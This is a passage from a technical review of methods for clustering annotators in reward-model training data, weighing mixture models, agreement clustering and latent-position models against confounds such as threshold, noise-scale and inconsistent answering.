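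The comparison also favours the methods that train several models, because for each country the researchers report the model with the highest margin on that country's own evaluation data. With a single model, there is nothing to choose from. This is a reasonable way to test whether the set of models contains a good one for each group, but it doesn't measure how many annotators EM-DPO placed correctly.

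The simulated annotators also fit the method's assumptions exactly. Each answer was drawn independently from the country's results, so a person's answers were related only through their country. Real Mexicans who support using the army probably also agree with one another on other questions, so an algorithm looking for four groups might find political groups that span several countries.

EM is also sensitive to its starting point, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge. If the K chatbots began as identical copies with equal shares, each annotator would belong equally to all of them, so the chatbots would all receive the same training and never separate. The researchers therefore start from groups found by k-means, an algorithm that places K centres among a set of points, attaches each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In the k-means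 row of the table, the points are numerical summaries of the texts that each annotator preferred. These summaries reflect the subjects of the prompts as well as the annotator's taste, so a poor start could lead EM to group people who saw similar prompts. A developer can at least run EM from several starting points and compare the groups.

They also say that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. That seems fair if the aim is to serve people better, but it is a weak defence of a claim that the groups exist.

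### Sorting comparisons instead of people

*MiCRo* (2025) attaches the hidden type to each comparison. Nothing in its formula refers to a person:

P(A preferred to B) = w₁(x) × σ(gap₁) + … + w_K(x) × σ(gap_K)

This method uses the Bradley-Terry mixture described earlier, with a reward model for each of K types. A small neural network, called a router, sets the weights w(x) based on the prompt x, so one type might get most of the weight on medical questions and another on jokes.

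This makes the method usable on the many public datasets that don't record who made each judgement, but it discards the evidence of consistency that comes from linking each annotator's judgements. Suppose half of all annotators pick short answers with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and one annotator picks the short answer ten times out of ten. A mixture over people gives that record a probability of 5.4%, nearly all of it from the half who favour short answers. A mixture over comparisons with the same fixed weights in effect draws a new annotator type for each comparison, so it gives the record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Such a model cannot represent a person whose preferences stay the same from one comparison to the next. Without linked answers it also faces the identifiability problems described earlier, although variation in the weights across prompts may help.

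The training procedure adds a penalty on unequal weights to prevent a single reward model from dominating. This is sensible if the data contain several kinds of preference, but the penalty still favours using all K models when the data contain only one.

MiCRo's experiments used two datasets in which people or models had rated answers on several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer2, or humour and scientific rigour in RPR. The researchers turned the ratings on each quality into comparisons, with the higher-rated answer as the winner, and removed pairs from the training data if all the qualities agreed on the winner. They then mixed the remaining comparisons without labelling which quality each one came from. The disagreement in the data therefore came from comparing answers on different qualities, so an answer could win on humour and lose on rigour even if every annotator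 had the same preferences.

The method separated the qualities well on these data. On RPR, its best reward model for each quality averaged 92% accuracy, compared with 66% for a single reward model. On HelpSteer2, the average was 81%, a relative improvement of about 7% over the single model. But the researchers used test results to pick the best model for each quality, so these figures show that a suitable model existed, not that the system would have selected it.

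The second stage gives a fairer comparison. The router received a description of what the user wanted and was trained on 50 labelled examples per quality. Its accuracy on RPR was then 82%, compared with 66% for the single model and 78% for a mixture whose weights ignored the prompt. On HelpSteer2, accuracy was 78% with the router and 76% for both the single model and the mixture. Most of the gain on RPR therefore came from having several reward models, and a smaller part from the router.

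MiCRo's results are good evidence that a mixture can separate several criteria in pooled judgements. The method never uses an annotator's identity and doesn't assign annotators to the hidden types, so the results aren't evidence about groups of annotators, even though the paper calls the types "subpopulations".

### Clustering by agreement

A developer can also group annotators without modelling their preferences, by checking who tends to give the same answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this for labels such as "positive" or "hateful". For every pair of annotators, the method takes the texts that both labelled and calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

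kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label half of 100 texts "hateful" and agree on 80 of them. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. When annotators can give several labels to one text, the method replaces kappa with the Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two annotators share divided by the number that either of them used. It then treats one minus the agreement score as the distance between two annotators and uses k-means to group those who are close together. The researchers take the majority label for each text within each cluster and train models on these labels.

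The method assumes that two people who give the same labels share a perspective. It needs annotators who labelled enough of the same texts for kappa to measure their agreement reliably. In GoEmotions, one of the English datasets in the study, 82 annotators labelled between 3 and about 4,800 texts each, and three texts are too few to show much about a person's agreement with others.

The researchers set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text, usually three. They prefer an odd number because it prevents ties in a vote. This is convenient for combining the clusters' predictions, but the number of people a developer hires per text is unrelated to how many kinds of people there are.

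Only 15 of the 40 datasets involved clustering. In the other 25, the same few people had labelled every text, so each annotator counted as a cluster. The earlier finding that cluster models outperformed models of individual annotators comes from these 15 datasets. The researchers took a majority vote of the models' predictions and scored the result by macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that gives each category equal weight. The cluster models beat the individual models in 11 of the datasets, and also beat a single model trained on majority labels in 11.

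The most striking case is a set of Nigerian Pidgin social media posts that eleven annotators labelled for sentiment, with one of them labelling nearly half of the texts. The majority-label model scored 23.5, the individual models 24.0 and the cluster models 51.4. A single model trained to predict all the clusters' labels at once reached 71.8. However, 55% of the texts were negative, and a model that called every text negative would score about 24. The two weaker approaches had probably learned little more than the most common label, so much of the improvement may come from a training run that worked. The majority-label models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common label.

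A deeper problem with using these scores as evidence of groups is that the researchers scored every approach against the majority label, so a cluster with a real minority view would lower the score whenever its view prevailed. A high score means that clustering recovers the majority's opinion well from uneven data. That is useful for building a hate speech detector, but it gives little evidence about whether the clusters hold different perspectives. High agreement within the clusters wouldn't show that they do either, since the algorithm grouped those annotators because they agreed.

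### Points instead of groups

The remaining methods give each annotator a position in a space of possible preferences, without assuming that annotators fall into types. The distance between two annotators reflects how much their preferences differ.

Poddar and colleagues introduced one such method, variational preference learning, in 2024. It has two parts. An encoder reads all of an annotator's comparisons and returns an estimated position z, with a margin of uncertainty. A decoder then takes a prompt, an answer and z, and returns a score for that annotator. Training adjusts both parts together to maximize

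average log-probability of the annotator's choices given z − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the annotator's estimated distribution of positions is from a standard normal distribution. The KL term keeps the encoder from inferring too specific a position from only a few choices. The encoder can place new annotators without retraining once they have made some comparisons.

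The weakness is that the decoder may ignore z, a problem known as posterior collapse. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that this happens in practice. The encoder returns nearly the same position for everyone, and the system becomes a single reward model again. A developer might not notice, because the system still produces a separate score for each annotator.

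A small calculation shows why collapse can be the best solution to the training problem. Suppose z is a single number, and placing an annotator at 1 with a variance of 0.5 carries a KL penalty of 0.60. Suppose also that knowing z raises the average probability of the annotator's choices from 0.60 to 0.65, which adds about 0.08 to the log-probability of each one. If training sums the log-probabilities over a person's comparisons and β is 1, ten comparisons add 0.80, which outweighs the penalty. Five add only 0.40, so the model gets a better training score by ignoring the differences between annotators, even though they are real.

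On a simple dataset called Pets, in which all annotators answer one prompt and differ in the animals they like, the encoder placed the two types of annotator in separate regions. On UF-P, which has varied prompts and either two or four types of annotator built into the data, each favouring a quality such as honesty or helpfulness, the encoder placed all the types in the same region. Kim and Kim attribute this failure to sparse and noisy data, the difficulty of representing preferences about long texts as one position, and decoders that can predict most choices from the prompt and answers alone.

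One test for collapse swaps the winner and loser in every comparison in an annotator's record. This creates an imaginary annotator with exactly opposite choices, whom the encoder should place at a different position. On Pets, an encoder built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B passed this test. As training went on, the average position of the swapped annotator became roughly the negative of the original (about −0.8 for someone at 0.8), while the uncertainty stayed the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the original and swapped positions fell to zero, so an annotator's position could carry no information about what they preferred.

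The swap test is one of the more practical checks because it takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the true groups. It works best across many annotators at once, since one person's position may stay near zero after a swap simply because they have no consistent preferences. If nobody's position moves, the model isn't using personal information, but the test doesn't show whether the annotators agree with one another. UF-P was built to contain different types of annotators, so the merged cloud there was a failure of the method. With real annotators, a merged cloud could equally mean that the annotators don't form distinct groups.

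Passing the test is also limited evidence that positions reflect preferences, because it shows only that they depend on choices, and choices depend on many things besides preferences. Kim and Kim also build the mirror property into training, with a penalty that is smallest when swapped annotators point in opposite directions and have the same uncertainty. They report that this reduces collapse and improves the prediction of preferences. But a model trained this way will tend to pass the swap test, so its developer needs another check, such as whether predictions get worse when annotators are given one another's positions.

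Low-rank reward models are a simpler way to give people positions. They rest on the same idea as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* and *Preference Completion*, with each annotator having their own weights on a few shared reward functions:

score for annotator i = w(i,1) × f₁ + w(i,2) × f₂ + … + w(i,r) × f_r

A low-rank reward model scores answers with a weighted sum of r shared functions, and each annotator has their own weights. If r is 2, f₁ rewards brevity and f₂ rewards warmth, then a pair of weights describes each annotator. The model is called low-rank because of the table of scores with a row for every annotator and a column for every answer. Every row is a combination of the same r basic rows, although a table like this could have thousands of independent ones. Developers can learn the shared functions from everybody's data, which leaves only r numbers to estimate for each person.

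*MiCRo* provides some evidence that a few examples can be enough. It tests HyRe, a method that trains several reward models and then reweights them to suit a new user. With MiCRo's reward models and 16 labelled examples for each quality in RPR, this reweighting reached 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for MiCRo's own router. It reached only 68% with HyRe's own reward models, so the result depends heavily on how good the shared reward models are. The "users" here were again qualities such as humour and clarity, and a real person who wants a mixture of them might need more examples.

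A developer can group annotators by running k-means on their weights, but the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of units. For example, suppose four annotators have weights on brevity and warmth of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and (1, 1.5). They differ more on warmth, so k-means with two clusters separates those who want warmth from those who don't. If the developer halves all the brevity scores and doubles everyone's weight on brevity, every prediction stays the same, but the weights become (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), and the best two clusters now divide the annotators by brevity. One remedy is to compare annotators by the scores they would give to the same set of answers, because those scores don't change with the units.

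### Choosing a method

The table sets out what each method requires and how it is most likely to mislead.

| Method | Data required | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assignment | Several linked comparisons per annotator, and a value for K | K reward models and one group per annotator | Splits a uniform or continuous population into sharply different groups |
| Soft assignment (EM) | The same, and a good starting point | K models, group sizes and membership probabilities | Settles on groups that reflect the starting point |
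| Mixture over comparisons | Comparisons with their prompts; no identifiers | K reward models and their weights for each prompt | Separates questions or criteria that look like groups of people |
| Agreement-based clustering | Labels from annotators who judged many of the same items | Clusters, with a majority label from each | Groups people on too few shared items, or by how readily they apply a label |
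| Variational preference learning | Linked comparisons from many annotators | A position for each annotator and one reward model that uses it | Posterior collapse |
| Low-rank reward model | Linked comparisons on varied answers | A few shared reward functions and each annotator's weights | Has arbitrary units, which can change any clusters drawn afterwards |

The experiments in *Beyond Majority Voting* are the only ones described here that sorted real people, and they had no independent record of who belonged together. The others used planted types or treated different questions as different users. A developer with linked records and no strong reason to expect separate types would probably do best to start with a low-rank model, because it can represent both groups and a continuum. If the annotators' scores on a common set of answers then form clusters, soft assignment is a reasonable next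 step. Hard assignment is easier to run, but it will exaggerate the differences it finds if each annotator has made only a few comparisons.

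## Groups that reflect strictness or carelessness

Any of these methods can return well-separated clusters even when all annotators rank the items in the same order. Differences in thresholds can cause this in ratings or yes-or-no labels, and differences in noise scale can cause it in comparisons too.

### Three clusters of tweet annotators

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, sorted annotators by how they labelled tweets. Their data came from EXIST 2024, a dataset in which six people judged whether each tweet was sexist. The researchers described each of the 348 English annotators by three features:

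- yes rate, the share of tweets that the annotator called sexist;
- agreement rate, how often the annotator's label matched the majority of the six;
- label entropy, which is 0 for someone who always gives the same label and 1 for someone who says yes exactly half the time.

They put the features on a common scale and ran k-means with every K from 2 to 20. Three clusters gave the best silhouette score, 0.43. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The paper only numbers the clusters, but they could be named based on their yes rates.

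| Cluster | Annotators | Average yes rate | Average agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| Middle | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| Low threshold | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

As Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, label entropy is calculated from the yes rate, so the three features contain only two pieces of information. Entropy is the same for an annotator who says yes 20% of the time as for one who says it 80% of the time. When they left out the yes rate and asked for three clusters again, two of the English clusters had average yes rates only 6 points apart, compared with about 20 before.

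Annotators could produce these yes rates even if they all ranked the tweets in the same order. Suppose they share a ranking from least to most sexist, and the tweets' scores follow a bell curve. An annotator who says yes only to tweets scoring at least 0.77 standard deviations above the average would say yes to 22% of them. Thresholds 0.15 standard deviations above the average and 0.36 below it give 44% and 64%. Annotators with the highest and lowest of these thresholds would label 42% of the tweets differently, but they would always agree on which of two tweets was more sexist.

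Thresholds would also explain why the low-threshold cluster agrees least with the majority. In the English test set, leaving out ties, the majority called 39.3% of tweets sexist. If everyone ranks the tweets in the same order, an annotator who calls 63.5% of them sexist differs from the majority only on the extra 24.2%, and agrees on the other 75.8%. The low-threshold cluster's actual agreement was 72.4%. The same calculation gives 95.5% for the middle cluster, well above its actual 86.8%, so annotators must also make errors or disagree about the order.

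For the 390 Spanish annotators, the silhouette score was higher for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.349), but Mohammadi and colleagues chose three. With two, one cluster included annotators with yes rates from 7% to 89%, and the researchers wanted to train separate models for people who differed that much. Three clusters also matched the English design. This is a reasonable way to decide how many models to build. But the researchers chose three clusters partly because the clusters' yes rates were far apart (27%, 47% and 68%), so those gaps aren't evidence that there are three types of Spanish annotator.

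The yes rates also depend on which tweets people saw. Each English annotator labelled one of 58 blocks of about 57 tweets, and no tweet appeared in two blocks. Even if the organisers had assigned tweets to blocks at random, the yes rates of annotators with the same threshold and an expected yes rate of 44% would have had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. Mohammadi and colleagues give the blocks as a reason not to cluster annotators on the content of their tweets, but the same problem affects yes rates.

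The published counts suggest that the clusters partly follow the blocks. In one block, all six annotators were in the high-threshold cluster. If clusters were unrelated to blocks, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 58 blocks would be about 1 in 200. About 17 blocks contained all three clusters, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The annotators in a block full of high-threshold annotators may really have high thresholds, or the block may contain few sexist tweets. The labels alone can't show which, because nobody outside the block labelled those tweets.

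### When a threshold is a value

Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the clusters as different perspectives, arguing that annotators "genuinely perceive sexism differently" and that a majority vote discards this information. Different thresholds for calling something sexist are compatible with that view. Two people can agree that one joke is worse than another and still disagree about whether either is sexist, perhaps because one is more worried about letting a demeaning remark pass and the other about accusing somebody unfairly. A moderator deciding which posts to remove needs to know where people would put the threshold, so this disagreement may matter more to them than any difference in how people rank the posts.

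A high yes rate can also come from annotators who say yes readily to most questions, or who may have assumed that researchers studying sexism expected to find a lot of it. To find out, a developer could ask the same annotators about unrelated qualities, such as whether a tweet is funny or angry. Someone who says yes readily to everything probably has a habit of saying yes, whereas someone who does so only for sexism may hold a view about sexism. Asking what should happen to the tweet would also help. Giving everyone the same borderline examples would make the labels more uniform, but it wouldn't reveal the cause, because annotators may follow an instruction they disagree with.

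Different thresholds don't require a separate model for each cluster, even when they reflect values. Mohammadi and colleagues trained separate models, but if the annotators order the tweets the same way, one model can learn that order from everyone's labels, and the developer can then apply a different cutoff for each level of strictness. Pooling the labels would be especially useful here, since the low-threshold cluster has only 49 members and many tweets have just one label from it. Separate models are worth having if the clusters order the tweets differently.

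A researcher could test this with the existing labels, because annotators in the same block saw the same tweets. If an annotator who calls 22% of the tweets sexist shares an ordering with one who calls 64% sexist, and neither makes errors, the second says yes to every tweet that the first does. If their labels are unrelated, the first says yes and the second says no on about 8% of tweets, which is four or five in a block of 57. The researcher could count such tweets across the blocks that contain both kinds of annotator. Errors would produce a few, but a count close to what unrelated labels would give would be hard to reconcile with a shared ordering.

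### Careful and careless annotators

An annotator's noise scale, unlike their general threshold, still matters when they compare answers. If everyone prefers A to B by a score difference of 1, an annotator with a noise scale of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a noise scale of 0.3 picks A 57% of the time.

A mixture model can easily misclassify these annotators as two types. Over 20 such comparisons, the careful annotator picks the preferred answer about 18 times on average and the careless one between 11 and 12 times. If half the annotators were careful and half careless, a mixture model that had learned these two rates would place 97% of the careful annotators and 92% of the careless ones correctly. It would therefore produce two distinct types with confident memberships. Because the usual mixture has no term for noise scale, it would represent the difference as a score gap of 2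 for one type and 0.3 for the other. A developer might conclude that one group strongly prefers short answers and the other hardly cares about length.

Market researchers know this problem well, though they usually call a mixture model a "latent class model" and the noise scale just "scale". *Scale Constraints*, a manual page from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, warns that a mixture model can sometimes form segments that differ mainly in response error and not much in real preferences. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is really variation in how randomly they choose.

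*Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review that found most published health preference studies analysed differences between people without controlling for scale. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A*, which used a latent class model on the choices of 57 patients, states that it did not separate differences in scale from differences in preference.

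An annotator with a low noise scale is not necessarily careless. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines scale by how strongly a person responds to things outside the model, relative to the things inside it. Suppose a reward model measures only the length and tone of an answer. An annotator who checks every fact will often choose a long, cold answer because it is correct, and sometimes a short, friendly one for the same reason. Under this model, the choices of even the most careful annotator in the dataset can look almost random. Before discarding annotators with low noise scales, a developer should check whether a model with more features predicts their choices better.

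### Proportional scores and reversed majorities

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, pointed out that the scale of a choice model's scores depends on the amount of error in the data, with more error producing smaller fitted scores. Two groups with identical preferences can therefore have different fitted weights, so comparing the weights one at a time is misleading.

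If the groups differ only in noise scale, however, one group's weights should equal the other's multiplied by a single number. Suppose the careful group gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1. If that number is 0.15, the careless group's weights are 0.3 and 0.15, and both groups still treat a unit of brevity as worth two units of warmth. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, makes the same point about travel. A pure scale effect changes a traveller's sensitivity to time and to money in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much they would pay to save an hour. If the second group's weights were 0.3 and 0.9 instead, noise scale couldn't account for the difference, because that group values warmth more than brevity.

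A developer can test for proportional weights in three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each group and add up the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both groups together, with the second group's weights equal to a positive constant times the first group's.
3. Compare the fits. With ten features, the separate models have 20 weights and the proportional model has 11 free numbers, so proportionality imposes nine restrictions. In a large sample, if the separate models' log-likelihood is more than about 8.5 higher, proportionality fails at the usual 5% level.

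Large reward models have too many parameters for this comparison, but a developer can have each group's model score the same pairs of answers and plot one group's score gaps against the other's. If the groups differ only in noise scale, the points should lie near an upward-sloping straight line through the origin. The careless group's gaps will be small and poorly estimated, so scatter around the line is weak evidence of a difference in preferences.

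A simpler test is to look for pairs of answers where most of one group prefers A and most of the other prefers B. Multiplying a score gap by a positive noise scale moves the chance of picking A closer to 50% or further away, but never across it, so a difference in noise scale alone can't cause a real reversal.

The developer needs pairs that could reveal a reversal. Suppose one group has weights of 2 on brevity and 1 on warmth, and the other has weights of 1 and 2. If answer A is one unit shorter and one unit warmer than answer B, both groups choose A 95% of the time. If A is one unit shorter but B is one unit warmer, the group that values brevity more chooses A 73% of the time and the other group chooses it 27% of the time. If one answer is usually better in every way, the dataset will contain few such conflicts, and the developer can conclude little from a lack of reversals.

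Small samples also produce false reversals. If 20 careless annotators each have a 57% chance of picking A, the chance that fewer than half pick A is 18%. With 200 annotators, it is about 1%. A developer who checks hundreds of pairs with 20 careless annotators each should expect dozens of apparent reversals even if everyone has the same preferences. A safer approach is to collect new judgements on the pairs with the largest apparent reversals and see whether the reversals persist.

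Both tests need comparisons that were not used to form the clusters. In the earlier example, hard assignment split indifferent annotators into two groups. Those groups would seem to disagree on the comparisons used to sort them, but on new comparisons both would pick A about half the time. Some carelessness does persist in new data, because an annotator who has misunderstood which button means "better" reverses every preference consistently. A small group whose scores are the reverse of everyone else's is more likely to have misread the instructions than to want worse answers.

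### The dispute over scale and taste

Some researchers have tried to build the distinction into the clustering itself. In a scale-adjusted latent class model, which Hess and Train trace to Magidson and Vermunt in 2005, each person belongs to both a preference class and a scale class:

weights of an annotator = scale of their scale class × weights of their preference class

Two classes of each kind give four combinations. If the scores depend on ten features, the model needs 20 preference weights and one free scale, while an ordinary mixture with four types needs 40 weights. Magidson (2018) recommends these models because ordinary mixtures can fail to separate preference from scale, and because the usual criterion for choosing K often selects too many segments to interpret easily.

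Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that attempts to separate differences in scale from differences in preference weights are misguided. They agree that people differ in scale, but choices depend only on the product of scale and preference weights. If both vary between people in unknown ways, the data can't determine how much of the variation comes from each. For example, someone's estimated weights could all be large because their scale is high or because they care more than other people about everything.

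Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between pairs of travel routes, which differed in time and cost. Their initial model gave the time and cost weights normal distributions and allowed them to be correlated. Adding a separate random scale raised the log-likelihood by about 307 with only one extra parameter. Earlier studies would have taken this improvement as evidence of differences in scale. But multiplying the weights by a random scale also changes the shape of their distribution, so the better fit might come from the new shape instead.

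To remove that advantage, they gave both the weights and the scale lognormal distributions, which allow only positive values. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the extra scale no longer added a new distribution shape. The improvement fell to about 3, and the estimated variation in scale was indistinguishable from zero. The large improvement in the first comparison therefore wasn't good evidence that Danish travellers differed in scale. They may still have differed, because correlated weights can absorb differences in scale.

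Hess and Train apply the objection to scale-adjusted classes. An ordinary mixture already lets its types differ in scale, since each type has its own weights. The adjusted model also lets scale differ within each preference class, and its scale estimate will include the effect of anything that makes weights rise and fall together within a class. It will probably fit better than an ordinary mixture with the same number of preference classes, but it also has more combinations of preference class and scale to fit with. An ordinary mixture with as many types as combinations would be more flexible still.

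Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, presented their model as a way to account for scale alongside taste. Hess and Rose reject that interpretation, and they note that Fiebig and colleagues concede that their own similar model can be understood as one with a more flexible distribution. Magidson's case is more practical, since he was still proposing scale-adjusted classes in 2018 as a way to get more meaningful segments. His case has some merit. If an ordinary mixture finds four types whose weights form two proportional pairs, that would be an odd coincidence if the types were unrelated, and two preferences at two scales is a simpler description. But it doesn't show whether the people with smaller weights answered carelessly or have weaker preferences.

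Hess and Train report that Keane and Wasi compared several models on ten datasets in 2013. A model with freely correlated weights fit some datasets best, while others were best fit by a model in which scale was the only source of correlation, or by one with uncorrelated weights. A developer therefore can't know in advance which model will best fit their data.

The objection matters less for the proportionality and reversal tests, because they check only whether groups differ in some way that noise scale can't explain. If the weights clearly aren't proportional, noise scale alone isn't the explanation. Failing to reject a scale-only model is much weaker evidence. According to Hess and Train, it may just mean that there is too little data to detect anything else.

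If two groups have proportional weights, separate reward models would rank every answer in the same order, so a developer who only wants to pick the best answer gains nothing by separating the groups. The reason one group's weights are smaller matters more when the developer adds up scores across groups with different preferences. A group that cares less about the outcome should perhaps count for less in that sum. But if its members care just as much and were clicking carelessly, their small scores understate how strong their preferences are.

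Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or repeating the old ones won't reveal the cause, because weak preferences and careless answers look the same in both. Other kinds of information can help. Hess and Rose accept models that tie scale to measured characteristics of the person or task, or that estimate it jointly from additional measurements, such as survey engagement. For annotators, a few comparisons between a sensible answer and a string of random words would help. Almost everyone strongly prefers the sensible answer, so someone who often picks the random words is probably not paying attention.

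These measurements still depend on assumptions about preferences. Hess and Train warn that when a model links scale to a personal characteristic, the estimate will also include any difference in preferences associated with that characteristic. For example, annotators who respond quickly may be careless, but they may also prefer short answers and choose them without finishing the long ones.

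## Groups that reflect unstable answers, wording or task assignment

A careless annotator who prefers short answers will still choose them more often than not, so the preference will become clear over enough comparisons. An annotator with no preference still has to respond. They may pick the longer answer because it looks like more work went into it, leave the slider near the middle, or go by whatever they noticed first. Annotators who share a habit will look alike and seem to disagree with those who have other habits, even though none of them has a preference.

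### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same question twice, months apart, gave close to random answers on several political issues. People seem to give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the pattern of answers a great deal.

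Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the judgements used to train chatbots often have the same problem, especially on questions about values. They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the annotator wants, and Ghafouri and colleagues would drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, so it depends partly on what stood out at the time. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task or from not reading the answer. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, clearly justifies methods that model people's differences, and even genuine preferences can be unsettled.

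Constructed preferences are the hardest type to handle. Psychologists have found that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher, and that they react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers still contain information. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a measurable weak preference, and a developer can defend training on it. Grouping becomes difficult when contexts differ systematically between annotators. If half of them always see the question in a context that favours A and the other half in one that favours B, the same weak preference will look like two opposite ones.

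The researchers propose four checks, each of which asks for the same judgement under different conditions:

- temporal consistency: the annotator judges the same item again later;
- framing consistency: the annotator judges the same content in different words;
- order consistency: the two answers swap places;
- cross-item consistency: the annotator judges different items that involve the same value.

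For a choice between two answers, the first three scores are the share of repeated items on which the annotator chooses the same answer. An annotator choosing at random would score about 50%. For ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating two ratings as the same if they are within about 15 points.

One recommendation is to give each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items, making up 5–8% of that person's work. Each person would then have to label at least about 190 items. With 19 comparisons each, as in PRISM, the same share would allow only one or two repeats. That is enough to estimate how unstable annotators are on average, but not to tell which of them are unstable.

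### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individuals rated similar items consistently in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

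Some of these differences were probably deserved. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers weren't identical. The PluriHarms observations came from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those pairs the researchers themselves expected different ratings. For example, they thought that a question about winning the trust of children under 12 online should rate as more harmful than a similar question about teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were cases in which an annotator rated the worse prompt clearly higher, as expected. (The main text defines these categories differently, but its definitions don't fit the total of 240.)

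The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. In these pairs, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels, although both involved defeating safety systems. But the average rating also fell from 79.6 for the first request to 64.7 for the second, so annotators in general may have seen a difference in content that the researchers didn't. That explanation fits less well for a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app, because the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

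A robustness check in the appendix uses 43,933 similar pairs from PRISM instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator contradicted themselves on more than half of similar pairs seems to be based on this larger set. The figure is hard to interpret because matching on prompts alone would include different answers to the same prompt, which may deserve different ratings.

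The strictest comparison uses only cases in which an annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. In 44 of these cases the ratings were at least 15 points apart, and the researchers sorted those 44 into the four types.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Ratings by one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
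| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

These percentages describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among consistent answers. They also classified the cases by judgement, based partly on the reply's quality and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes and take this as support for the scheme, but the result was close to guaranteed because they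 had already decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting.

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids the selection problem. Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, random choices would agree 50% of the time, and 68% is what we would expect from someone who picks their favourite with 80% probability on each occasion. A developer could cluster on strong preferences only, as long as annotators mean roughly the same thing by "much better".

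Instability also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. These annotators may have been much more consistent than annotators who give preferences because similarity is closer to a matter of fact.

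### A cluster that looks permissive

Random answers are a bigger problem when they go with higher or lower ratings than when they only blur the differences between groups. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency went with lower harm ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Annotators' average ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm ratings, and the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest.

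The researchers did not cluster the annotators, but an algorithm that sorted people by their harm ratings would probably put many of the inconsistent annotators into the lower-scoring cluster. A developer might call that cluster "permissive" and train a reward model for it that tolerates more dangerous answers, even though these annotators may not find such answers acceptable.

Random answers alone could make a cluster look more permissive. Suppose careful annotators give a set of harmful prompts an average rating of 70, while others share their views but place the slider at random half the time. Random placements average 50, so the second group would average 60 and look more permissive. But on harmless prompts that careful annotators rate at 10, the second group would average 30 and look stricter. People who are really permissive should rate both kinds of prompt low. Checking a cluster's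 ratings of plainly harmless prompts is therefore an easy way to distinguish permissive annotators from those who often answer at random.

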